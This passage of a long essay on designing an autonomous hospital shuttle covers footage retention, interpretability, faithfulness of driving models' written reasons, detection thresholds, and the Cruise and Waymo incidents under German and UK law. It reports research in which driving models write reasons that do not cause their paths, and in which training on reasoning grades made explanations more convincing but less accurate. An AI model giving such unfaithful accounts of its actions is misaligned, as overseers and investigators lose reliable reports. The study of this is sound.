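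Germany's Federal Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in 2018, when a driver wanted to use his dashcam footage after a collision. The court held that filming the road continuously and without a specific reason broke data protection law, but it still allowed the footage as evidence. It also noted that a camera can overwrite its recordings at short intervals and save them permanently only after a collision.

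The shuttle's recorder should keep only the last five minutes of footage, and save them if the shuttle collides or brakes hard, or if a passenger or the operator presses a button. If 2,000 people walk past during a ten-hour day, this five-minute loop contains about 17 of them at any time. Keeping everything for 72 hours would store about 6,000 appearances, and for six months about 360,000.

Some evidence will still be lost. Suppose a cyclist swerves to avoid the shuttle, falls, and complains to the police two days later. The images will be gone if the detector missed him, the shuttle did not brake, and nobody pressed the button. A 72-hour loop would have kept them, but it would also have stored images of about 350 times as many people. The five-minute loop seems the better choice for a slow vehicle with an emergency button, but a faster vehicle, whose near misses are more dangerous, could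 justify a longer loop.

### Disputes over footage

Encryption and access rules protect stored images from thieves and curious employees, but not from a court order. According to a San Francisco police training document that the news site Motherboard published in 2022, driverless cars record their surroundings continuously, their footage could provide leads, and investigators had already used such footage several times. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objected that the cars would become roaming surveillance cameras. Waymo and its competitor Cruise replied that they require valid legal process before releasing footage, though Cruise said it makes an exception when people are in imminent danger.

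The police have a good argument for access to footage in individual cases. In 2025 Los Angeles police published video from a Waymo car that showed a hit-and-run driver injuring a pedestrian, and asked the public to help find the driver. Few people would want the company to withhold such video. The objection is to the scale of collection. A warrant limits what the police may take in one case, but not how much footage exists for them to request, and passers-by never agreed that images recorded for steering could also be used as evidence. Short retention will let some hit-and-run drivers escape, but it is the only measure that limits both the amount of footage and its use as evidence, because an operator cannot hand over images it has already overwritten.

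Access rules that let the operator alone decide who sees the images can fail in the opposite direction, by keeping evidence from regulators. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. California's vehicle authority said Cruise had shown it the video only up to the first stop. Cruise insisted it had shown the full video. The authority suspended the company's driverless permits. A law firm hired by Cruise found that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection but had not mentioned the dragging. In 2024, Cruise admitted to filing a false report with federal regulators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

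The shuttle could prevent such a dispute by automatically sending an encrypted copy of every saved incident to the accident authority, which would hold the key. The operator could then not edit or withhold that copy. However, this would create a second store of sensitive images, which the authority would have to protect, and a second organisation that the police could approach with a warrant.

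## What making a system comprehensible costs

The accident authority may have every image the shuttle saved and still not know why the vehicle failed to brake. A driving program whose reasoning people could follow would help, but many engineers believe that such programs drive worse than opaque ones. Whether they do depends mainly on the kind of input. Comprehensibility can also require extra time, reveal data, and lead people to rely on a system when they shouldn't.

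### Simple models and accuracy

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability, particularly for data with meaningful features such as a person's age. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether somebody will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. CORELS, a program that searches for short lists of rules, found three rules that together were about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

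COMPAS is a weak comparison, however, because, as Rudin notes, experts designed it without any standard machine-learning method, and people could read it if its owner published it. Her other cases are better evidence. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build a black box, a model too complicated for people to follow, and then explain it. Models that people could read directly performed just as well. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms' performance on the same data differed by at most 1 per cent. Interpretable results then helped the team find problems in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions considerably.

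Rudin also offers a conjecture about why accurate simple models may be common. Many different models usually fit a limited amount of data about equally well, and the larger this group is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. Finding that simple model can take a lot of computation. The designer can explicitly choose how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. CORELS, for example, minimises the share of errors plus a penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point.

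Camera images are harder because a single pixel means nothing by itself, so a short list of rules about pixels would be useless. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, the winning neural network's five guesses missed the right label for 15.3 per cent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 per cent for the best competitor, which used image features that people had designed. This shows only indirectly how much accuracy a comprehensible system would lose, since few people could have followed the competitor's calculations either, but Rudin accepts that neural networks bring major gains here.

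Her answer is a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training pictures. It might classify a bird as a sparrow because the bird's head resembles a stored sparrow's. When Chaofan Chen and colleagues tested this design on bird photographs in 2019, it lost at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. But the network also learns how to measure resemblance, so although the shuttle's engineers could see which stored coat a pedestrian's coat matched, they might not learn why a dark coat at dusk matched nothing.

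The shuttle's designers can confine this problem to one part of the software. A neural network turns the images into a list of people and objects with their distance and direction, and readable rules use the list to determine whether to brake. The list consists of meaningful features, so Rudin's argument applies to the rules. However, the rules cannot use information the list omits, for example that a pedestrian is looking at her phone. Many newer driving models avoid this loss by using one network to go from images to a planned path, but they have no readable list.

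### Driving models that write out their reasons

Some of these models write a short text about the scene before they plan. The model in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) names the cause of a manoeuvre, such as a stop sign, and then plans the next six seconds. To measure the text's effect, NVIDIA trained the same model with and without written reasons. The errors below are average distances between the path a human driver took and the closest of six paths the model proposed. The small model has 0.5 billion parameters and the larger one has 3 billion.

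| Test | Path only | With written reasons | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes, small model, no route given | 0.971 m | 0.955 m | −1.6% |
| Ordinary scenes, larger model, no route given | 0.976 m | 0.908 m | −7.0% |
| Ordinary scenes, small model, route given | 0.834 m | 0.794 m | −4.8% |
| Difficult scenes, small model, route given | 0.994 m | 0.868 m | −12.7% |

NVIDIA also let the models drive in 75 difficult simulated scenes. The model with written reasons left the drivable area in 11 per cent of them, and the other model in 17 per cent. The model with written reasons had close encounters with other road users in 3 per cent of scenes, compared with 4 per cent for the other. NVIDIA calls this a 25 per cent reduction, but the difference is less than one scene, and the stated uncertainty is two to three percentage points.

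Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, found no benefit to driving from having models write out their reasons. They trained driving models on about 50,000 samples and scored their driving over three seconds in simulation. A model that wrote reasons scored 92.4 out of 100, one that did not scored 92.6, and one that received no images scored 92.5. Without information about the car's speed, past positions and route, the score fell to 79.2. The models had apparently learned to continue what the car was already doing.

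The two results may be compatible. Over three seconds, carrying on as before is usually right, and Alpamayo-R1's small model improved by only 1 per cent over that period in ordinary scenes without a route. In difficult scenes it improved by 8 per cent. Written reasons therefore probably help most where driving is hard, although the evidence comes from NVIDIA's own tests. The comparison doesn't show whether the benefit comes from writing out reasons while driving or from training on them.

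The added delay is easier to measure. On a powerful workstation processor, the model took 29 milliseconds to plan a path without text and 99 with it. The text has about 40 tokens (words or parts of words). The shuttle travels 39 centimetres in the extra 70 milliseconds, so if the pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead, it would hit them at 7.7 km/h instead of 5.3. At the same rate, generating a 200-word explanation would take about half a second, or 2.6 metres of travel. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, describes verbose reasoning as too slow for real-time driving.

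An emergency brake that doesn't wait for the text avoids this danger, but then the text cannot explain an emergency stop, because the brake acted without it.

### Reasons that are not the cause

An explanation is faithful if it gives the actual cause of an action. Many explanations come from a second program that imitates the system, and Rudin points out that such a program can match the system's output for a different reason. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data.

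There is no guarantee that a driving model's path depends on the reasons it writes, although they look more trustworthy because the model itself produces them before it plans. The texts used for training may also be rationalisations. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026) compared texts by programs that could see which path the driver later took with texts by programs that could not. Human raters judged the texts by programs that could see the path less faithful and found more serious fabrications in them.

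Researchers test faithfulness by changing one thing and measuring what else changes. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to four driving models. The researchers rewrote the decision in a model's own text, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", while keeping the images the same. They measured how far the planned path moved and subtracted the movement that paraphrasing alone caused. For comparison, they blanked the cameras. They also checked how often the path in the unaltered scenes ended on the side that the text stated.

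| Model | Path shift, text deleted | Path shift, decision changed | Path shift, cameras blanked | Path ends on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| ORION (different scenes) | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

For AutoVLA and ORION, having some text mattered more than its content. Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the content, but changing the decision moved its path only a fifth as far as blanking the cameras. When Song and colleagues inserted a contradictory decision from another scene into their model's reasoning, its simulation score fell only from 92.4 to 92.2.

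A driving system can be right to barely change its path when someone alters its text. If the cameras show a truck on the left and the text has been changed to "nudge left", a good driver ignores the text, so a certifier should not demand that the path follow every altered word. But if the path hardly depends on the text, the text is poor evidence of why the vehicle moved as it did.

The measure in the last column does not require altering the text. Its results look worse for the Alpamayo models, whose paths ended on the stated side about as often as chance would predict. The measure may be too harsh on small movements, because a car that moves slightly right on a road that curves left still ends up on the left. In another test, Manalu and colleagues erased the object that a model had given as its reason. The new text no longer mentioned the object, but the new path did not always match that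 text.

Training can make explanations more convincing but less accurate. When NVIDIA rewarded a version of Alpamayo-R1 only for good reasoning, the average grade from an AI judge rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share of cases in which the path matched the stated manoeuvre fell from 62 to 53 per cent. When NVIDIA also rewarded agreement between text and path, the share rose to 85 per cent and the average path error fell from 2.12 to 1.92 metres. Agreement is only part of faithfulness, since a text can describe a manoeuvre correctly without having caused it. The Alpamayo-R1 that Manalu and colleagues tested had not received this training, but Alpamayo-1.5 had received similar training and still did poorly on stated directions.

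*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) also reports that rewarding consistency between observations, reasoning and actions made a driving model more robust in unfamiliar situations. In both cases, training for more consistent explanations improved the driving as well.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could identify which things in a scene affected the car. At a junction, for example, a green light may be why the car proceeds, while a parked van is irrelevant. The best model answered 70.6 per cent of the questions correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Models that answered better did not plan more accurate paths, although with so few models only a strong relationship would have shown up. The safest conclusion for a certifier is that neither a fluent explanation nor a good path shows that a model has understood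 the scene.

### What explanations give away

Detailed explanations can reveal information about a model's training data. One common kind shows how strongly each part of the input influenced the result, for example as a heat map over a picture. Reza Shokri and two colleagues used such explanations to guess whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This can work because a model's predictions are often more confident for records it was trained on, so small changes to those records affect the predictions less. The guesses were clearly better than chance on some data sets and hardly better on others. If the shuttle's maker trained its detector on pictures from the hospital entrance, a correct guess would reveal that a particular person had been there.

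Explanations by example can leak private information even more directly. The kind of network Rudin prefers for images justifies its answer by showing parts of training pictures. On the shuttle, it could show a stranger's coat and crutch.

Explanations also make a model easier to copy, as Smitha Milli and three colleagues showed in 2019. Suppose a model multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Someone who sees only the totals needs about 1,000 queries to work out the weights, but one query is enough if each total comes with an explanation that shows how much every input matters. The researchers proved that simple neural networks can also be copied efficiently with such explanations, and in their experiments this took orders of magnitude fewer queries than copying from predictions alone.

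A competitor could use the copy to save development costs, and an attacker could use it to search at home for a clothing pattern that hides the wearer from the detector. Rudin doubts the argument for secrecy, because a system that people can game once they understand it was probably badly designed. This reply works well for credit scores, since somebody who pays off debts to improve his score becomes a better borrower. It is less convincing for a pedestrian detector, because every real detector has weaknesses and an attacker who finds one brings no comparable benefit to society.

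Explanations leak more information as they become more detailed and as people make more queries. An on-screen message such as "waiting for a cyclist" reveals almost nothing. The maker should therefore restrict heat maps and similar tools to named engineers and investigators, and log their queries.

### Explanations and reliance

A good explanation leads people to follow a system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, but experiments often find that explanations make people follow it in both cases. Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that people who judged product reviews or answered law school admission questions did better with AI advice. Adding explanations did not improve their results, but it made them more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

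Simple models can have the same problem. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and four colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. People who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes on unusual apartments, perhaps because the details distracted them.

Average accuracy can hide this danger. In an invented example, the shuttle proposes 100 ways to pass an obstacle, of which 90 are safe. Without explanations, the remote operator accepts 80 of the safe proposals and 3 of the unsafe ones. With explanations, she accepts 88 safe proposals and 6 unsafe ones. Her correct decisions, including rejections of unsafe proposals, rise from 87 to 92, but she also approves twice as many unsafe manoeuvres.

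Explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make checking easier. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found this in 2023 studies with 731 participants, many of whom solved mazes with AI help. When the task was hard and the explanation made a wrong answer easy to spot, people followed fewer wrong answers. Another remedy is to make people think before they see the AI's advice, for instance by asking for their own answer first. In an experiment by Zana Buçinca and two colleagues with 199 participants, such measures reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants liked the most effective ones least.

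The content of a message also matters. Jeamin Koo and colleagues put 64 people in a driving simulator with a car that could brake automatically. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove worse, while those who heard only the reason, such as an obstacle ahead, drove better. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings. None of these studies tested trained remote operators, who see the same vehicle every day and may learn when to doubt it, or may stop checking.

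### Explanations for the shuttle

Passengers need a short message such as "stopping for a cyclist". The shuttle can insert the detection that triggered the brake into a fixed phrase, so the message reports the trigger correctly even if the detector has mistaken a pushchair for a bicycle. If the detector is unsure, the screen should read "stopping for an obstacle". This costs little beyond the screen and some programming, and it doesn't delay braking because the brake acts first. Passengers cannot steer, so relying too much on the message does little harm, as long as they know the emergency button works whatever the screen shows.

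The remote operator has to decide whether the shuttle may pass a parked van. She needs video with the detected objects marked on it, so that she can see if the shuttle has missed somebody. A persuasive written explanation would hinder her. She should also choose a path herself before the console shows the shuttle's proposal. If this adds ten seconds to each of three calls a day, passengers wait half a minute longer a day in total. The operators' irritation may be a bigger problem, because it could lead them to click on any path just to see the proposal.

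An investigator has time and needs the real cause. Storing the reasons for decisions, as IEEE 7001 requires from level 4 upwards, takes little storage: a 40-token text recorded ten times a second for ten hours takes up about 60 megabytes. But given the experiments on faithfulness, an investigator should treat such a text as a claim to test. She can replay the saved images through the same software and change one thing at a time. If the shuttle brakes in the replay when the pedestrian's coat is light instead of dark, the dark coat probably contributed to the failure.

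To let investigators replay a decision, the maker has to archive every software version and give them access to the network, which exposes the maker's trade secrets and possibly some training data to another organisation. The replay also needs the camera images. The recorder may overwrite these, for example after a near miss that nobody reported in time, and the investigator then has only the written reasons and no images to check them against.

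## Conflicts among traffic law, safety and service

The shuttle's screen reads "stopping for an obstacle" when its detector's confidence in what the cameras show is low. Whether the shuttle should brake in such a case depends on a number its engineers choose.

### The detection threshold

The detector gives each possible pedestrian a score between 0 and 1, and the shuttle brakes hard if the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold means fewer missed pedestrians but more needless stops, which endanger standing passengers and can cause the car behind to hit the shuttle.

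Suppose a fleet of 14 shuttles has to brake for pedestrians 100,000 times a year, half of all misses injure the pedestrian, and one needless stop in 2,000 injures a passenger or someone in the car behind. These figures, like those in the table, are invented.

| Threshold | Pedestrians missed per year | Needless emergency stops | Pedestrians injured | Others injured | All injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
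| 0.8 | 10 | 100 | 5 | 0.05 | 5.05 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.25 | 5 | 5.25 |

The middle threshold causes the fewest injuries, but a pedestrian hit by the shuttle will usually be hurt more seriously than a driver with a stiff neck. If the authority considers an injured pedestrian more than six times as bad as the other injuries, the lowest threshold is the best of the three. Each shuttle would then make a needless emergency stop about every five hours.

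Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and reducing both takes a better detector or a second sensor. Designers can make this trade-off less severe by having the shuttle brake gently at a score of 0.2 and hard at 0.5. They could also raise the threshold whenever a car is close behind, but a pedestrian would then have less protection because of a tailgater she may not see.

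Needless braking can also be illegal. German traffic regulations forbid drivers to brake hard without a compelling reason when someone is following. A child in the road is clearly such a reason, but a court would have to decide whether a shadow that the software misclassified as a child also counts.

### Stopping and staying put

Once the shuttle has stopped, it may still be in danger or endanger others. A minimal risk condition is the state a vehicle enters when it can no longer continue safely. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the name is misleading. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the term, requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, so the remaining risk need not be minimal.

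One analysis uses two reports commissioned by Cruise to reconstruct the October 2023 collision in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian after another car had hit her.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps onto the crossing, and the robotaxi is moving at 9 km/h |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane, and it has sped up to 22 km/h |
| −2.9 | The other car hits her |
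| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, and immediate braking would still avoid contact |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It begins to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), which Cruise filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, the software was designed to decide after each collision whether the car should pull over out of traffic or stay where it was, depending on factors such as the point of impact and the severity. In this case the software classified a frontal collision as a side collision and therefore chose to pull over. Remote staff connected within five seconds, when the car was already moving. Koopman adds that the car stopped only because a wheel was slipping, and that it might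 otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres.

Pulling over after a crash is often sensible, because a car standing in a lane can cause a second crash. But it is safe only if the software has correctly identified what the car hit. Koopman argues that having just lost track of a pedestrian should have been enough reason for the car to wait for a person's approval. Waiting may block the road for seconds or minutes, but a wrong move can kill someone. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said that a car running the corrected version would have remained stationary. The company has since closed, and NHTSA ended its investigation with *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025). Its investigators had found five collisions, three of them with injuries, among 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians.

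Waymo's cars had the opposite problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights in nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat dark signals as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 that day. Sometimes, however, a car sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer.

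Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with California's utilities regulator that 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation began to far exceed their usual volume, and 55 minutes later the company suspended its service. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or others had to retrieve the remaining vehicles. The 1,593 stops include some caused by ordinary congestion rather than dark signals.

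A cautious rule for one car can block a city when many cars follow it at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 10, but receive 25 during a power cut. The queue then grows by five cars a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait seven and a half minutes. Many of these cars are stopped in junctions, although all of them are behaving as designed.

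Accounts of the harm differ. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company's representative acknowledged at a January hearing a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles. The later filing mentions two cars that emergency crews had to move. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that at least three cars hindered the emergency services, that an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and that firefighters heading to two fires found the road blocked. It also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this must be the number of stops, because Waymo had only 829 cars there.

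Waymo can now mark a region as having a power cut, so that its cars send fewer requests to remote staff. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that a manager told the city that cars in such a region need not send any. This should prevent the queue, but it also removes a check. Whether the check was worth having depends on how often remote staff answered "no" at dark junctions, which Waymo's filing doesn't give.

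In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues that the definition of a minimal risk condition should set a minimum standard that excludes simply pausing in a live lane where a human driver would not. He also suggests that a system that needs to pause this way may not deserve to be classified as highly automated. His proposal would help regulators more than engineers, who would still have to specify where the vehicle should go instead.

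The shuttle's designers have an easier task because its route is only three kilometres long. They can list in advance the lay-bys and bus stops where it may wait, and exclude the underpass and the hospital's ambulance entrance. If the shuttle loses contact with its operator but its driving and sensing systems still work, it should continue to the next place on the list. After a collision, or if it cannot identify what it has touched, it should stay where it is until a person has looked at the images.

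### Turning traffic rules into conditions

The law on dark signals is clear, and the car was able to follow it. Many other rules are harder for a machine to follow. To let software check a rule, engineers establish when it applies, replace its words with quantities that sensors can measure, and then write the result as a formula in temporal logic, which lawyers can compare with the statute.

German drivers must generally keep far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop even if it brakes suddenly. The shuttle needs 12.3 metres to stop from 20 km/h. If the car ahead brakes from the same speed at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in about 2 metres, so the shuttle needs a gap of about 10 metres. If "suddenly" means only 5 metres per second squared, about 9 metres is enough. The engineer has to choose a braking rate, but neither figure is in the regulations.

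The formula also needs an exception for when another car cuts into the gap and leaves the shuttle too close through no fault of its own. Sebastian Maierhofer and colleagues, who translated German motorway rules into temporal logic in 2020, suspended the distance rule for a short time after a car cuts in. Without this exception, a vehicle could obey the rule only by braking hard, which might hurt the people behind it.

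Other terms are hard to translate into precise rules because they depend on judgement. California requires a driver approaching a pedestrian on a crossing to exercise "all due care" and to reduce speed or take any other action necessary for the pedestrian's safety. An engineer could turn this into "while a pedestrian is on the crossing in the vehicle's lane, its speed must not increase". The Cruise car would have broken this rule more than five seconds before the collision, because its speed more than doubled while the pedestrian was in its lane. Its software had correctly predicted that she would be out of the lane before the car arrived. Koopman considers the acceleration inconsistent with the law. The engineer's rule is stricter than the statute, which allows other precautions, but a car that followed it would probably have been slower and further away when the other driver hit her.

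An engineer can handle such terms in two ways. She can choose a number, which everybody can check but which will be wrong in some situations. Or she can train a model on examples that people have judged careful or careless, which may fit more situations but gives a certifier no written rule to check. German courts have differed even on "walking pace", which sounds easy to measure, putting it at about 7 km/h in some cases and about 10 km/h in others.

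### The school buses

Texas law on stopped school buses is unusually easy to formalise. A driver who meets a bus that is picking up or dropping off pupils with its signals on must stop and wait until the bus moves off, the bus driver waves them through or the signals go out. The temporal operator "until" covers the whole rule, and the bus driver's wave is the only part that is hard for a camera to recognise.

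Waymo's cars repeatedly broke the rule against passing a stopped school bus in Austin, and Georgia schools had similar complaints in Atlanta. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, traces the failure to a feature meant to keep the cars from obstructing priority vehicles, which included school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predicted the intentions of other road users. Some cars then stopped for a bus, calculated that they were in its way, and drove past the extended stop arm to clear the road for it.

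Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. It declared a formal recall in December. The report describes the remedy as software that no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

The violations continued. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and asked its remote staff whether this was a school bus with active signals. An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past, according to the preliminary findings of the US accident investigation agency, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The human check made things worse. The shuttle's designers should therefore require a second confirmation for an answer that lets the vehicle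 proceed, as for the release of a remote stop, but not for one that keeps it stopped.

In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had fixed the defect, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The regulator said that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported the update complete. The update may still have reduced the rate of incidents, though the law requires a driver to stop every time. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, and most of a school year followed. To illustrate with invented figures, if 40 per cent of the incidents fell into those two months and 60 per cent into eight later months of term, the monthly rate would have dropped by more than 60 per cent.

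Waymo argues that its cars do better than human drivers. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, its chief safety officer mentions thousands of encounters with school buses every week and more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in the Austin school district. Five human drivers also passed the bus on 12 January. The comparison requires knowing how often each group met a stopped bus, and neither figure shows this. It also sets a low standard, since drivers who pass a bus with its stop arms out are a poor benchmark for automated cars.

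The school district had asked Waymo in November to stop operating while school buses were on the road, and said the company refused. Waymo would have lost some rides by pausing at those hours, and passengers would have been somewhat inconvenienced. Since the incidents continued, a pause looks reasonable in hindsight, at least until outsiders had checked the fix.

These were failures to comply, because nobody at Waymo had decided that its cars should pass school buses. By contrast, when a shuttle crosses a solid line to get round a parked van, its maker has decided to break the rule under certain conditions and can tell the authority what they are. An assessor can object to that decision before the shuttle carries a passenger, whereas the bus problem appeared only on the road.

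Two more Waymo recalls in 2026 involved a choice between hazards. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, where stopping can be dangerous because of the traffic behind. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars that might drive into freeway construction zones, in some cases because the software put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. A certifier should therefore test how a car handles such hazards in combination, including after updates that seem unrelated.

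### German law

Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required driverless vehicles to be able to obey the traffic rules within their approved operating area. If a vehicle could continue only by breaking a rule, it must put itself into a minimal risk condition, which the act defines as a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. This comes close to the floor that Smith wants.

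The act also requires the stopped vehicle to suggest possible manoeuvres to its technical supervisor, a person who can monitor it remotely, and to send her the data she needs to judge them. She may then approve one so that the vehicle can continue. If she instead prescribes a manoeuvre that would endanger somebody, the vehicle must not carry it out and must remain in a minimal risk condition.

The shuttle behind the van therefore stops, proposes to cross the solid line and waits for approval. A person decides on every exception, and the operator can record it. However, the act does not list the breaches that a supervisor may approve, so two supervisors may treat the same van differently. The procedure also resembles the confirmation requests that overwhelmed Waymo's staff, and it would fail in the same way if a storm blocked every shuttle's route at once.

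German law sets two further rules for unavoidable accidents. The vehicle must value human life above property and animals, and if several people are in danger, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics such as age. The shuttle may therefore hit a parked car to avoid a pedestrian. The act settles this conflict without a supervisor, who would be too slow to respond.

### British law

The UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 regulates results more than procedures. To be authorised as self-driving, a vehicle must be able to travel "safely" and "legally" without human control or monitoring. The act defines "legally" as travelling with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so it doesn't demand perfect compliance. Ministers must publish a Statement of Safety Principles, which must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads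 in Great Britain safer than they would otherwise be.

The "careful and competent" driver is a more demanding standard than the average driver, the baseline in Waymo's crash statistics. British courts already use almost the same words to decide whether someone drove carelessly, but they judge one person's conduct in one situation afterwards, while the authority has to judge software beforehand for all the situations it may meet. Careful drivers may also make mistakes that a sensor would not, and a vehicle could match these drivers overall while failing in situations that any of them would find easy.

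The principles are supposed to settle such questions. The Department for Transport asked for evidence on them between June and September 2025, and it expects the full act to be in force in the second half of 2027. Until ministers issue the statement, manufacturers know whom their vehicles will be compared with, but not how.

The parked van is less of a problem in Britain because the Highway Code allows a driver to cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle, if necessary and if the road is clear. The German rule on solid lines has no such exception, so a manoeuvre that is lawful in Britain may need a supervisor's approval in Germany, although the danger is the same. Even under the British rule, engineers have to define "necessary", for example by deciding whether the shuttle should first wait a minute in case the van's driver returns.

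### Strict compliance or sensible exceptions

One argument for strict compliance is that other road users can predict a vehicle that always follows the rules. Another is that a certifier can check the vehicle against a list, without deciding whether each breach was wise. Allowing exceptions also creates a risk across the fleet, because if one shuttle misjudged oncoming traffic, every other shuttle would make the same mistake.

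The argument against strict compliance is that legislators wrote traffic rules for people and expected them to use judgement. In 2018 the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform in Britain and did the preparatory work for the 2024 act, asked whether self-driving cars should sometimes mount the pavement, for instance to let an ambulance through, or edge forward through a crowd. A vehicle that never does either may cause harm by obeying the rules. German law excuses a driver who breaks a traffic rule to avert a danger that clearly outweighs the breach. The JRC also warns that road users who know an autonomous vehicle will always stop may take advantage of it.

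Much of the disagreement disappears when we consider the purpose of the breach. Few supporters of strict compliance would forbid a shuttle to cross a line to let an ambulance pass, because this protects someone. Their argument is stronger when the shuttle would cross only to keep to its timetable, because it can wait or ask instead. A van that blocks the road for an hour is an intermediate case, since patients may miss their treatment if the shuttle waits.

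Whether the vehicle can reliably recognise the exception matters just as much. The Waymo cars that drove away from a school bus applied something like a sensible human exception, getting out of the way of a vehicle with priority, but misjudged the situation. A shuttle with a clear view of 200 metres of empty road has much better grounds for crossing a line. The authority should therefore require compliance by default and accept only exceptions the maker has written down beforehand, with conditions the sensors can check. Passing a school bus that is showing its signals should not be among them. A supervisor could approve each use at first, and the authority could drop that step for an exception once the records show that she almost never refuses it. The maker also needs to rank the rules in case several conflict at once.

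## Methods for choosing between conflicting requirements

Designers can settle a conflict between requirements by ranking the rules, setting limits, adding up weighted penalties, or writing rules with exceptions.

| Method | Input | Procedure | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | A minimum grade for each attribute and one goal | Discard every design below a minimum, then take the best of the rest | One design | No design meets every minimum |
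| Weights | Costs on a common scale and a weight for each | Multiply, add up and take the lowest total | One design | Some compromises can never win |
| Ranked rules | A violation score for each rule and an order of priority | Let higher rules override lower ones | The best option, or several unranked ones | A trivial breach of a high rule outweighs a serious breach of a lower one |
| Rules with exceptions | Situations, responses and exceptions | Find the rule and the exception that apply | One response | Two rules demand opposite responses |

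### Limits first

Suppose the authority requires at least a B for safety and a C for both security and privacy, and the operator wants as many trips as possible to be on time. The grades and percentages for these four designs are invented.

| Design | Safety | Security | Privacy | Trips on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared password | A | D | C | 97% |
| Separate accounts | A | C | C | 96% |
| Separate accounts, code for every command | B | B | C | 91% |
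| Separate accounts, unblurred video | A | C | D | 98% |

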